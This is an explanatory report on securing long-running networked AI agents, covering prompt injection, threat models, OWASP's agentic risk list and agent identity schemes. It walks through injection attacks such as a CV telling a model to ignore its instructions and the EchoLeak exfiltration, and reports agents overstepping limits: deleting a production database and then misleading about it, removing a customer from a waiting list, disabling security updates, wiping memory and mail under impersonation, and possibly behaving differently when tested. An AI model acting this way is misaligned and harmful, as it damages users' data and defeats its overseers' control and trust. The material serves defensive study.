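# Security and operational control of long-running networked AI agents

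## What long-running agents are and how they differ from ordinary network services

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, carries it out through another program, reads the result and chooses again. A long-running agent keeps working, or stays on call, across many sessions. It keeps its memory between sessions, holds credentials (the keys, tokens and certificates that prove identity or grant access), and often starts on a schedule, without a prompt from anyone. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys and configures it. Its principal is the person, organisation or agent on whose authority it acts. Inside a firm, the operator is usually the firm and the principal an employee or a department.

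Agents of this kind reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a personal agent on 8 September, and about six weeks later more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That figure counts accounts, and the number of agents at work on a given day may be much lower. Muse shops for its users so much that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to get the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits, as Osmonbekov reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026). OpenAI's counterpart, Dots, became available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December and is on by default for large business customers. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a television drops in price some weeks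 after the user bought it. The agent notices, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

### One cycle of the loop

A manufacturing firm might hand its routine purchasing to an agent. The agent reads mail from suppliers, keeps notes between sessions, starts other agents to compare prices, and bargains with agents that the suppliers run. The firm is the operator and its purchasing manager is the principal. The agent has access to a mailbox, the stock database and an order system that commits the firm to pay.

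A schedule starts the harness at seven in the morning. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that feeds it input, runs its tool calls and stores its state. A tool is any function or service the agent can call, such as a shell, a mailbox or a payment interface. The model keeps nothing between calls to it, so the harness must put everything the model will need into one long text: the operator's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the notes from the last session, and a new email from a supplier quoting a price for steel brackets.

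The model reads this text and produces more text, including a request in a fixed format to call a tool. In this case, the request is a query to the stock database for the number of brackets left. The harness runs the query, adds the answer to the end of the text and sends it all back to the model. That completes one cycle. The next might fetch last year's price, and the one after that might draft a reply. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes the same process, with the agent fetching data and tools for the model several times. The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no tool request.

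Some tool calls run code, such as a short program the model writes to compare delivery costs. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it from affecting anything outside. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company hosts agents for its customers. Its design separates the sandbox from the harness and both from the session, a log that the harness only adds to. Credentials for outside services are kept in a vault, and a proxy fetches them when a call needs them, so neither the generated code nor the harness handles them. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. The log, some files and a set of access rights persist in such a design, while the running programs are temporary. OpenAI sells a similar arrangement through an interface with durable sessions, recovery and hosted sandboxes, which it opened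 for public testing in September (OpenAI, 2026).

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a year of correspondence with suppliers will not fit. One remedy is compaction, in which a summary replaces older messages. Another is stored memory, in which the agent writes notes, summaries and files and reads them again in later sessions. Anthropic warns that both require irreversible choices about what to keep before anyone knows which details will matter. A summary might record that a supplier agreed to a lower price but omit the condition that the price applies only to large orders. The agent would then start its next negotiation with a false belief, even though no outsider had tampered with its memory.

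To compare prices, the purchasing agent starts one sub-agent for each supplier's catalogue. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task, and it has its own loop and its own text. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern as a coordinating agent that routes pieces of work to specialised ones. The purchasing agent receives only short reports, not the catalogue pages behind them, so it must largely trust what the sub-agents report.

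### The two connection standards

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common way to connect an agent to its tools. An MCP request names the tool and supplies its arguments. In the version the project released on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every request is self-contained, and the tool's name is in a header, so a gateway can read it and allow or refuse the call. The project reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. It also quotes Austin Parker of honeycomb.io as saying that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries the company receives each month.

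Agent2Agent, or A2A, connects agents to one another. An agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and delegate tasks to that agent with no person in between. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the standard, whose first stable version came out in March 2026 and added signed cards. The purchasing agent would use MCP to reach the stock database and A2A to reach a supplier's agent. Unlike the database, the supplier's agent acts for a principal who wants a higher price.

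### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the agent treats as instructions although its principal did not give them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, December 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so. The candidate only had to write something that the recruiter's system would read, without having any access to the system itself, and every supplier who can send mail to the purchasing agent could try the same.

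This happens because the harness joins the operator's instructions, the stored notes and the supplier's email into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The model predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) contrasts this with older systems, which keep commands and data in separate channels. In an agent, an email enters with the same authority as the user's request.

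Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values separately so that the database never interprets a value as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent defence, because they have no internal distinction between instructions and data. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", where a deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Blocking known phrases does little, since an attacker can always reword the attack.

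An agent that ignored every instruction in the text it reads would avoid the problem but be of little use, because some of those instructions are legitimate. A supplier may write, for example, that orders now need a reference number or that the catalogue has moved. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, compares an agent that follows such instructions to a web page that loads scripts as it runs. A browser can usually identify the address a script came from and confine the script. It is harder to establish where an instruction in an agent's input came from, and the available ways of confining it work only some of the time. Persistent attackers have so far got past both markers that separate instructions from data and programs that look for instructions hidden in data.

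### Comparison with a conventional service

Suppose the purchasing agent replaced an older program that checked stock every night and, when a part ran low, sent an order in a fixed format to the supplier's web interface. Their work overlaps, and they need access to some of the same systems.

| | Nightly ordering program | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| What fixes its behaviour | Code that programmers wrote and tested | The model, the operator's instructions, stored notes and whatever text has just arrived |
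| Validating inputs | A fixed format; the program rejects anything else | Free text, with no reliable test for an injected instruction |
| Predicting its calls | A short list, readable from the code | Any sequence that its tools permit |
| State | Defined fields in a database | Notes and summaries in the agent's own prose |
| Credentials | One account, used at known points in the code | Several accounts, used when the model chooses |
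| Failure | Usually an error, a crash or a wrong value | Often a finished task with an unwanted action inside it |
| Repeating a run | Same input and state, normally the same result | Same input, possibly different actions |

The left-hand column makes conventional software look a little better than it is. Large distributed services also fail in ways that nobody can reproduce, and SQL injection was common for years. But an engineer can, in principle, read the ordering program and predict what it will do with a given input. Nobody can do that for the agent, and changing the model can alter the agent's behaviour even when the surrounding software stays the same. In a mild example from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as it neared its context limit, so engineers built resets into the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the resets were no longer needed.

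Unpredictable calls make permissions hard to set. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked industry how to establish least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs, when nobody can fully predict the required actions at deployment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, illustrates the risk of granting broad access and leaving the review for later. In its invented scenario, which is close to the purchasing example, an organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its finances, mail and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and through it gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the trusted agent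 took every action under its own identity. Each step would be familiar from attacks on ordinary over-privileged accounts.

Errors in an agent's saved state are harder to notice than errors in an ordinary service's database. A wrong database value is in a known field, and a program can check it against a range or another table. A misleading sentence in the agent's notes has no such check, and it becomes part of the input to every later session that loads it, whether it came from bad summarising or somebody put it there.

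An agent's most important failures may not look like failures at first. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant achieved what the user wanted, but in a way the user had not approved. It made changes in the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. A conventional booking program would most likely have returned an error because the class was not yet open.

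Rerunning the agent would not necessarily have shown what happened. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, prompts that look identical can lead to different actions because the model's output is partly random, the rest of its context may differ, and the systems around it change. A clean test run is therefore evidence about how often something goes wrong, and a single run is weak evidence. An investigator may have only the log made at the time to work from.

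### Whether established principles still apply

Security engineers have dealt with unreliable and hostile programs for half a century, and many think the same principles, with some adaptation, apply to agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, since agents are IT systems that run on ordinary hardware and networks. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim et al., 2026) likewise treats agents as hybrids of a language model and traditional software that inherit the concerns of traditional software. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) returns to the design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975, and presents its own design as "the application of unchanged principles to this changed setting".

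One of those principles is complete mediation, which requires every request to pass a check that the program cannot bypass. It does not depend on the program being predictable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model as an operating system treats its processes, as untrusted code that may request anything, and for blocking forbidden actions outside the model. The paper examines eleven real attacks on agents and traces each to principles that the system's designers had failed to apply. In all eleven, information could flow somewhere it should not have. This is decent evidence that the old principles set the right requirements, though it is easier to match an attack to a principle afterwards than to write the rule that would have stopped it beforehand.

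In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) argue that existing security architectures assume deterministic programs, fixed permissions and predictable interactions, and that agents violate all three assumptions. Conventional access control identifies a principal, looks up its permissions and allows whatever falls within them. It largely ignores the purpose of a request and where the data will go next. Lazer and colleagues add that most current controls were designed for AI systems that run briefly, do one narrow job or work under human supervision.

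The two positions overlap, since Tran and colleagues also want least privilege and checks that the agent cannot bypass. The harder disagreement is over whether anyone can write the rules those checks will enforce. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but the permissions the purchasing agent needs depend on the mail it receives that day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for access that adjusts as the task changes, with explicit authorisation for anything beyond the current scope. But something has to translate "find us cheaper brackets" into a list of permitted actions. If a model does this by reading the supplier's mail, an instruction injected into that mail can affect the rules as well. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for formal verification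 of such rules, but acknowledges that checking whether they capture what the user meant remains an open research problem.

David C relays a simpler adaptation from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose information it is processing. While reading supplier mail, the purchasing agent could then do only what a supplier may do, such as submit a quote. Another component would have to place the order, using a price and a part number instead of the mail itself. This restores much of the safety of the old ordering program but gives up some of the flexibility that was the reason for replacing it.

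Tran and colleagues point out that a fixed rule can keep an agent from contacting an unapproved destination but cannot keep it from telling an approved one too much. The firm can restrict its agent's messages to existing suppliers, but the agent still has every supplier's bid in its notes, and bargaining consists largely of deciding which of those figures to mention.

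## Who or what can make an agent do harm

A threat model lists who or what could cause a system to do harm, what each can reach, and which design assumption proves false when they succeed. For the purchasing agent, the list has six entries: outsiders who write what it reads, other agents, the suppliers of its tools, users who exceed their rights, operators who make mistakes, and the agent itself when it goes beyond its task with no attacker involved.

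### Outsiders, other agents and tool suppliers

An outsider can attempt a prompt injection just by emailing the purchasing agent or publishing a page that the agent will find when it looks up prices. If the attempt works, the outsider can indirectly use the mailbox, the stock database and the order system, which the firm had assumed was impossible for people without access. A fraudster would want a payment, and a rival supplier would want to see the other bids.

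*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives an example based on EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Sotiropoulos co-leads the work on agents at OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. An attacker emails an organisation, with instructions hidden in the thread. Nothing happens until an employee asks the assistant to summarise the thread. The assistant then uses the employee's permissions to collect earlier messages and attachments and send them out, even though the employee never clicked on anything suspicious.

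A supplier's agent has a legitimate reason to write to the purchasing agent, so it can exaggerate a shortage or invent a competing buyer to get a better price without breaking into anything. An impostor could do more. Sotiropoulos describes a fake agent that registers with a copy of a real agent's description and then receives the instructions meant for the real one. Proper identity checks would catch the impostor, but they cannot establish whether the real supplier's agent is telling the truth. The firm's own sub-agents pose a similar problem, because one that has read a doctored catalogue may pass on false prices in an otherwise normal message. In each case the purchasing agent relies on a message because it recognizes, or seems to recognize, the sender.

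A tool's supplier can make an agent do harm through the tool's code, which may run with the firm's credentials, or through the text the tool returns, which becomes part of the model's input. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that attackers can publish malicious tools under names close to those of real ones. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a customer support agent uses a third-party scheduling component that received broad access at start-up. After an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on permission decisions it stored earlier, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A currency converter could give an attacker similar access to the purchasing firm, which had assumed that a component it once approved would stay safe.

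### Users and operators

If a purchasing agent applies its own permissions to every request, a warehouse worker with no authority to buy anything can have it order a new drill. This is the confused deputy problem again, except that the less privileged party works for the firm. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent with wide write access that installs software updates. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because whoever set it up assumed that anyone able to talk to it was entitled to everything it could do.

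Operators rarely intend harm, but they decide what an agent may use, so their mistakes can affect everything it does. A purchasing manager might grant an agent payment rights for a week's trial and forget to withdraw them. Another common mistake is letting a calendar agent read every meeting in the company when it needs only those of the person asking. Operators also may not know which agents are running or what they can access. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey reported by TechInformed, 82% of enterprises had found AI agents they did not know about, and 65% had had an agent-related incident in the previous year. Token Security, a security vendor, commissioned the survey. An "incident" can be anything from a nuisance to a theft, so the 65% figure gives little indication of severity.

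### The agent with no attacker present

The manager might tell the agent never to let brackets run out, and to ask before placing any order above £5,000. If the agent then places two orders of £4,000 in one afternoon, it has obeyed both instructions, but the firm has spent £8,000 without anyone's approval. In a real case of this kind, an assistant removed a stranger from a gym waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate classed the case as goal misalignment and unintended behaviour.

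In another example from the agencies' guidance, an agent whose goal is to keep a server running disables security updates because they would force a restart. This is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of its goal but defeats the purpose. The damage grows when the agent also misreports what it did. Sotiropoulos cites an agent on the coding platform Replit that invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about what it had done. An agent that exceeds its task can reach anything its credentials allow, so it can stay within its permissions and still do something its principal didn't want.

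### A two-week live study

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested several of these sources of harm together. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal agents, and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Each agent had its own virtual machine, persistent storage, an email account, access to a Discord server and unrestricted shell access. Each could rewrite its own standing instructions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Every agent had an owner, who corresponds to the operator in this report, and most of the attacks came from people other than the owner.

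The report describes eleven main cases, nearly all of them failures. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and obtained a list of 124 emails from an agent, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email, but it disclosed the number, along with bank and medical details, when asked to forward the whole email.

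Impersonation worked in some channels but not others. A researcher changed a Discord display name to match the owner's, but the agent noticed that the user ID was different. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempt. This time the agent accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, and reassigned administrator access.

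In one case, a researcher asked an agent to keep a secret and later to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher approved a drastic alternative, the agent reset its local mail account, which cut off its access to its mail and left the owner to reinstall the software. The secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. A user with no authority over the account, an incomplete set-up, and an agent that carried out a remedy far out of proportion to the problem all contributed to the harm. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the fault also lies with the harness's developers, who allowed unrestricted shell access, or with the company that trained the model.

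In another case, the model's provider caused a failure more directly. An agent running on Kimi K2.5 repeatedly stopped with an unknown error while answering questions about Hong Kong politics and research on censorship in language models. Shapira and colleagues attribute the errors to the provider's interface. The owner could not have prevented them by changing the agent's permissions.

Five other attacks failed. The agents did not act on instructions hidden in encoded text and images, or on fake administrator tags, which a researcher tried in more than 14 variations. They also refused to forge an email's sender address and to edit stored mail directly. When a researcher claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts, two agents rejected the story, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that the impostor had supposedly taken over. In the fifth case, an agent warned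 another that a researcher was probing both of them, and the second agent became more cautious.

The study shows that these failures can happen with real mail, chat and shell access, but not how often they happen. Shapira and colleagues did not set out to estimate failure rates, and they did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so a success rate cannot be calculated. Several researchers failed at impersonation before one found the private-channel method. The participants were also trying to cause trouble, and a careful operator would have granted less access. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and people prompted most of the agents' actions, so the results are more informative about agents under pressure from people than about agents left alone for two weeks.

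### What persistence and networking add

When an agent has persistent memory, an attack can take effect long after the attacker plants it. In another case from Shapira and colleagues, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. The agent saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document. The researcher later added "holidays" on which the agent should behave in particular ways. The agent then tried to get other agents to shut down, and after a further edit it removed people from the server. Anyone inspecting the memory file would have found only a link to rules the agent had helped write. In OWASP's example of an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini assistant, the planted text also altered the assistant's answers weeks later.

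The delay also makes mistakes by suppliers and operators more harmful. A supplier can change a tool long after the firm approved it. Any attacker can use an unnecessary permission until somebody removes it. Even a casual request can have effects that outlast the conversation. When a researcher asked an agent to watch a file, it started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the set-up was complete.

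An agent's access also grows over time. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, points out that agents commonly hold tokens, keys and login cookies that last indefinitely and need no approval for each action. An attacker who takes over such an agent gets every account it can use. That might be one mailbox on the agent's first day, but a year later it could include supplier portals, the accounting system and a record of every negotiation, so a single successful injection is worth many failed attempts to an outsider. An over-curious employee may also be able to get information from the agent that it learned from colleagues and that the employee has no right to know.

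A series of actions can cause harm even if each would have been approved on its own. Suppose a purchasing agent asks in March to read old invoices so that it can compare prices. In April it saves the login for a supplier's portal in its notes. In June it gains permission to correct suppliers' contact details, because out-of-date ones keep delaying orders. An email announcing a supplier's new bank account may then be enough to redirect a payment. Snyk's *Rogue agents* warns that controls which check each action in isolation miss such patterns. The patterns are even harder to detect when agents are networked, because the steps can take place in different organisations, each with only its own logs, and one agent's bad output can become another's input.

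### The OWASP list and the May 2026 guidance

Two published schemes classify these risks differently. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2025) sorts them mainly by the mechanism of attack. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance issued on 1 May 2026 by six agencies in five countries, sorts them into five classes: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools, and the outside world.

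| OWASP entry | What goes wrong | Closest class in the May 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Text in the input redirects the agent | Behaviour |
| 2. Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Structure |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Credentials or rights pass to the wrong party | Privilege |
| 4. Supply chain | A tool, model or outside agent is malicious | Structure; design and configuration |
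| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | No separate heading |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False content steers later sessions | No separate heading |
| 7. Insecure messages between agents | An attacker forges, alters or replays them | Structure |
| 8. Cascading failures | One fault spreads through linked agents | Structure |
| 9. Exploitation of human trust | A person approves harm on the agent's word | No separate heading |
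| 10. Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose | Behaviour; structure |

Both schemes treat excessive access as a central problem and cover agents that go wrong without an attacker. OWASP also proposes "least agency", which Aikido summarises as granting only the autonomy needed for safe, bounded tasks. The agencies are stricter, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work and to consider whether they could use a simpler method or drop the process altogether. A firm that followed this advice literally would not connect the purchasing agent to an order system that commits the firm to pay.

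The OWASP list has no entry for accountability, whereas the agencies describe a case in which several agents' decisions lead to a wrong payment, the logs are fragmented, and nobody can establish which component was at fault. The list also has no separate entry for exhausting an operator's resources, though OWASP's older list for language models covers it. The agencies mention stored memory only in passing. They rely heavily on human approval but hardly discuss the possibility that a confident but mistaken explanation will persuade the approver. Neither scheme has an obvious place for a supplier's agent that is what it claims to be and bargains well.

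Neither scheme ranks its risks by measured frequency. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names an incident for six of its ten entries, but none for identity abuse, insecure messages, cascading failures or misplaced human trust. The agencies illustrate each of their five classes with an invented scenario. Both schemes are useful for checking a design for overlooked risks, but an operator deciding what to fix first has to estimate how likely each risk is in their own deployment.

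### Insider, faulty program or attacker

Researchers disagree about what to compare an agent to when it exceeds its task without being attacked. Mallah compares it to an insider, because an agent with legitimate access can pursue the wrong objective from within the organisation, as a disloyal employee might. No colleague will notice its strange behaviour, and the skills it needs to work within the organisation would also help it get around oversight. Mallah therefore recommends observing agents covertly for long periods under realistic conditions, and treating a steady accumulation of credentials as a warning even if no alarm has gone off. The Australian Signals Directorate uses the comparison more narrowly, for a compromised agent whose access an outside attacker exploits.

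Others see rogue agents as faulty programs. Sotiropoulos, who also describes them as insiders, attributes their apparently deceptive behaviour to over-optimisation. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier discusses agents that targeted real people and organisations during a hacking test. After reading the prompt, he concluded that the agents had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them, and compared them to a genie. One reader replied that such incidents look like specification bugs, and another blamed the organisers for letting the agents write to the internet. A third objected that talk of runaway AI helps companies escape responsibility for their products.

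If the agent is a faulty program, the remedy is to correct its instructions and permissions, and the operator or developer is responsible for the result. But correcting the instructions is hard, because new wording may leave a new loophole. The reader who called these incidents specification bugs also doubted that alignment training alone would fix them, because a model that is better at achieving goals is also better at exploiting badly specified ones.

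*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the agent as an attacker by modelling it as untrusted code, which requires no view about its motives. Mallah also wants fixed controls outside the model to come first, arguing that a control that does not reason cannot be deceived. However, rules strict enough for a hostile program will also block some of the useful work of a well-behaved one. In 2024, Trend Micro instead sorted rogue AI by cause, calling it malicious if an attacker deployed it, accidental if it came from error or technical limits, and subverted otherwise.

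A daily spending cap in the order system would stop the second of the two £4,000 orders whether the agent was disloyal, faulty or hostile, so the choice of comparison hardly affects which control is best here. The choice matters more for testing. Repeated trials of a faulty program give a fair idea of how often it will split an order, but an agent that behaves differently when it detects a test, as the agencies warn some may, could pass every trial and still split orders in real use.

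An incomplete goal is enough to explain the gym booking and the split orders. The Replit agent's misleading answers are harder to classify, because the log may look the same whether the model produced plausible text by mistake or concealed a deletion. The faulty-program view therefore explains most of the cases described here that had no attacker. It is less useful for setting permissions, because a program searching for any route to its goal can end up trying the same gaps as an attacker.

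## How an agent proves which agent it is

The impostor in the study by Shapira and colleagues posed as an agent's owner, but an impostor can also pose as an agent. A supplier that receives an order from "the purchasing agent" needs to establish which program sent it and who will pay. Security engineers use "identification" for claiming an identity and "authentication" for proving it. Authorisation is a separate step that determines what the agent may do once it has proved its identity.

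### Five things an identity can name

DePriest, Wang and Malnick (2026) argue in *NIST and AI agents*, a post for the password-management company 1Password, that agent identity is several problems. One difficulty is that "which agent is this?" can refer to at least five things.

| What the identity names | Question it answers | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which language model chose the action? | A particular release from a model company |
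| Software version | Which harness code and tools were running? | The build that the firm installed on Monday |
| Deployment | Which job did the operator set this agent up to do? | Routine purchasing |
| Running instance | Which copy took this action? | The process that started at seven this morning |
| Responsible person or firm | Who answers for the result? | The firm, and inside it the purchasing manager |

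A supplier that wants to be paid mostly needs the information in the last row. An engineer tracing a wrong order needs to know the instance and the software version, and the model matters if its developer finds a fault in one release. If a single identifier covered all five, it would change with every software update, and suppliers would have to approve the agent again each time. If it covered only the firm, an investigator could not tell the purchasing agent from the firm's other agents. Booth and colleagues asked industry whether the data in an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task.

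Identity is harder to prove for long-running agents. A purchasing agent may have a new model, harness and process by next spring, with only its notes and name unchanged. It is the same agent only because the operator records it as the same agent.

### Workload identity

An API key is often the quickest way to give an agent access to a service. It is a long string that the service issues once and the agent sends with every request. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns that the key does not prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it. People also leave keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs.

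Workload identity replaces the stored key with a check of the running program, or workload. The best-known framework is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), and SPIRE is software that implements it. Suppose the manufacturing firm runs its purchasing agent in a container, a packaged program with its own files, on a rented cloud server. An administrator first configures a central identity server to let any process started from this container image, under this account, use the purchasing agent's name. Each machine also runs a small helper program. When the machine starts, the helper proves to the identity server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud company.

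At seven o'clock the harness starts and requests an identity from the helper. It has no password to send. The helper queries the operating system for the process making the request, the account it runs under and the image it came from. If these details match the administrator's rule, the harness receives a private key and a certificate, a signed document that ties the agent's name to the matching public key. In SPIRE the certificate lasts an hour by default, and the helper replaces it before it expires.

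The harness then connects to the stock database, which got its certificate in the same way. Each side checks that an authority it trusts signed the other's certificate and that the certificate is still valid. Each also signs part of the opening exchange with its private key, because certificates are not secret and an impostor could copy one. Someone who stole the private key as well could pose as the agent until the certificate expired, or for longer if they could stay on the machine and collect new ones.

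All of this identifies the harness, the part visible to the operating system. The certificate proves nothing about the model, which usually runs on another company's computers. Ten copies of the same container would normally share one name, so the certificate identifies the deployment but not which copy is using it. Sub-agents can be even harder to distinguish. If the purchasing agent runs its price comparisons as several loops inside one process, the operating system can identify only the process, not the individual loops.

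The check also works poorly on an employee's laptop. NIST notes that developers often use their own accounts to run agents locally, which lets the agents impersonate them. The operating system would report the employee's account whether the employee or the agent issued the command.

### What the Moltbook keys permitted

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents posted, commented and voted much as people do on Reddit, showed in early 2026 the risk of making a key the only proof of identity. According to Okta's *Agents run amok*, the site generated an API key for each agent at registration, and the agent used it to post.

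The security company Wiz found on 31 January that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database, according to its original disclosure, *Hacking Moltbook*. The database held 1.5 million agent keys, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. One missing database setting caused the fault, and the site's developer had left all the coding to AI. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the fault independently. Moltbook closed the last gap a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact.

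Anyone with the leaked keys could post and send messages as any agent on the site, including the most popular ones. Okta gives the example of a thief using a well-known agent to promote a cryptocurrency fraud. The keys gave no direct control over the owners' computers, but the damage could still have spread beyond Moltbook because some private messages contained working credentials for other services, such as OpenAI keys in plain text. Wiz also edited an existing post, so an attacker could have planted a prompt injection for thousands of agents to read.

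If each agent had instead kept a private key on its own machine and Moltbook had stored only the matching public keys, nobody could have posed as an agent just by reading the database. Someone able to edit the database might still have done so by putting their own public key under an agent's name. Tokens can get similar protection from a standard called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which NIST recommends as a defense against token theft. It ties a token to a private key that the sender must use with each request.

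Better keys would not have shown who was behind the accounts. Wiz found about 17,000 human owners, with an average of 88 agents each, and the site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script. A signature has the same limitation, because it proves that the sender holds a key but doesn't show whether a model wrote the message.

### Recognising agents from other organisations

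A supplier can't use a certificate from the firm's identity server to verify an agent unless it trusts that server. Two organisations can establish this trust by exchanging their authorities' public keys, which SPIFFE supports, but they have to agree to it beforehand. An agent needs another way to prove its identity to organisations that have no such agreement with its firm.

One option is a registry that lists each known agent with its owner, public key and status. NIST reports that many vendors are building registries for firms. Booth and colleagues suggest that SCIM, a standard for creating and closing accounts across several systems, could do the same for agents. But a registry lists only the agents that somebody has entered, and most firms in the Cloud Security Alliance survey had found agents they did not know about. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*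 (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said US agencies do not yet share a system for establishing an agent's identity.

In A2A, a supplier can sign the card that describes its agent. If an impostor copies the card and changes the address to redirect messages, the signature no longer matches, and an unchanged copy still sends messages to the real agent. The impostor can still write a new card and sign it with a new key, so whoever reads the card needs a trustworthy way to learn which key belongs to the supplier. A valid signature does not make the description true. Trustwave, a security company, showed that an agent can exaggerate its abilities on its card and attract most of the available tasks without faking its identity.

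Websites receive the widest range of unknown visitors, and a visiting program normally identifies itself with a line of text that any other program can copy. Under a draft standard called Web Bot Auth, the company running an agent publishes its public keys on its own domain. The agent signs each request, and the signature covers the name of the site and an expiry time. The request also includes a pointer to the published keys. The site fetches the right key, checks the signature and decides whether to admit the agent. Another site that receives a copy of the request will reject it because the signature was made for a different site.

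A signed request shows the site which company runs the agent, but usually nothing about the customer the agent is working for. Agents can also choose not to sign, and a missing signature proves little because people's browsers do not sign their requests either. NIST says that businesses may struggle to tell a consumer's agent from a human, especially when the consumer has given the agent their own password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, is in the early stages of developing agent credentials that would be bound to a user's identity.

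### Decentralised identifiers

All of these schemes rely on an authority such as an identity server, a registry or the owner of a domain. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this suits employees and fixed servers, but not agents that appear on demand, move between platforms and deal with strangers. Its design uses decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which the holder of a key can create without asking a provider. A public record, here on the Ethereum blockchain, links each identifier to its keys.

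The person or firm that controls an agent generates two pairs of keys. Only the administrative pair can change the public record. The agent uses the other pair for everyday signing, so a thief who takes the everyday key cannot permanently take over the identity. The agent then collects credentials, which are signed statements from issuers about its origin, its abilities and the rules it complies with. An issuer tests some of these claims by running a benchmark and calling the agent's listed tools. To check which model the agent uses, the issuer requests new text and looks for a watermark, a detectable pattern in the model's output. This check does not work for models without a watermark.

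When two agents meet, the first sends the second a random number, which the second signs together with its credentials. The first looks up the second's public key, checks the signature and confirms that the credentials are current and come from issuers on its trusted list. It then tests the second agent's current condition with a small task and a deadline, such as summarising a passage, fetching the date and computing a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the text. The agents can also compare hashes of their conversation so far to check whether either has lost part of it. A long-running agent that has replaced old messages with a summary would fail this comparison unless its harness had kept the originals.

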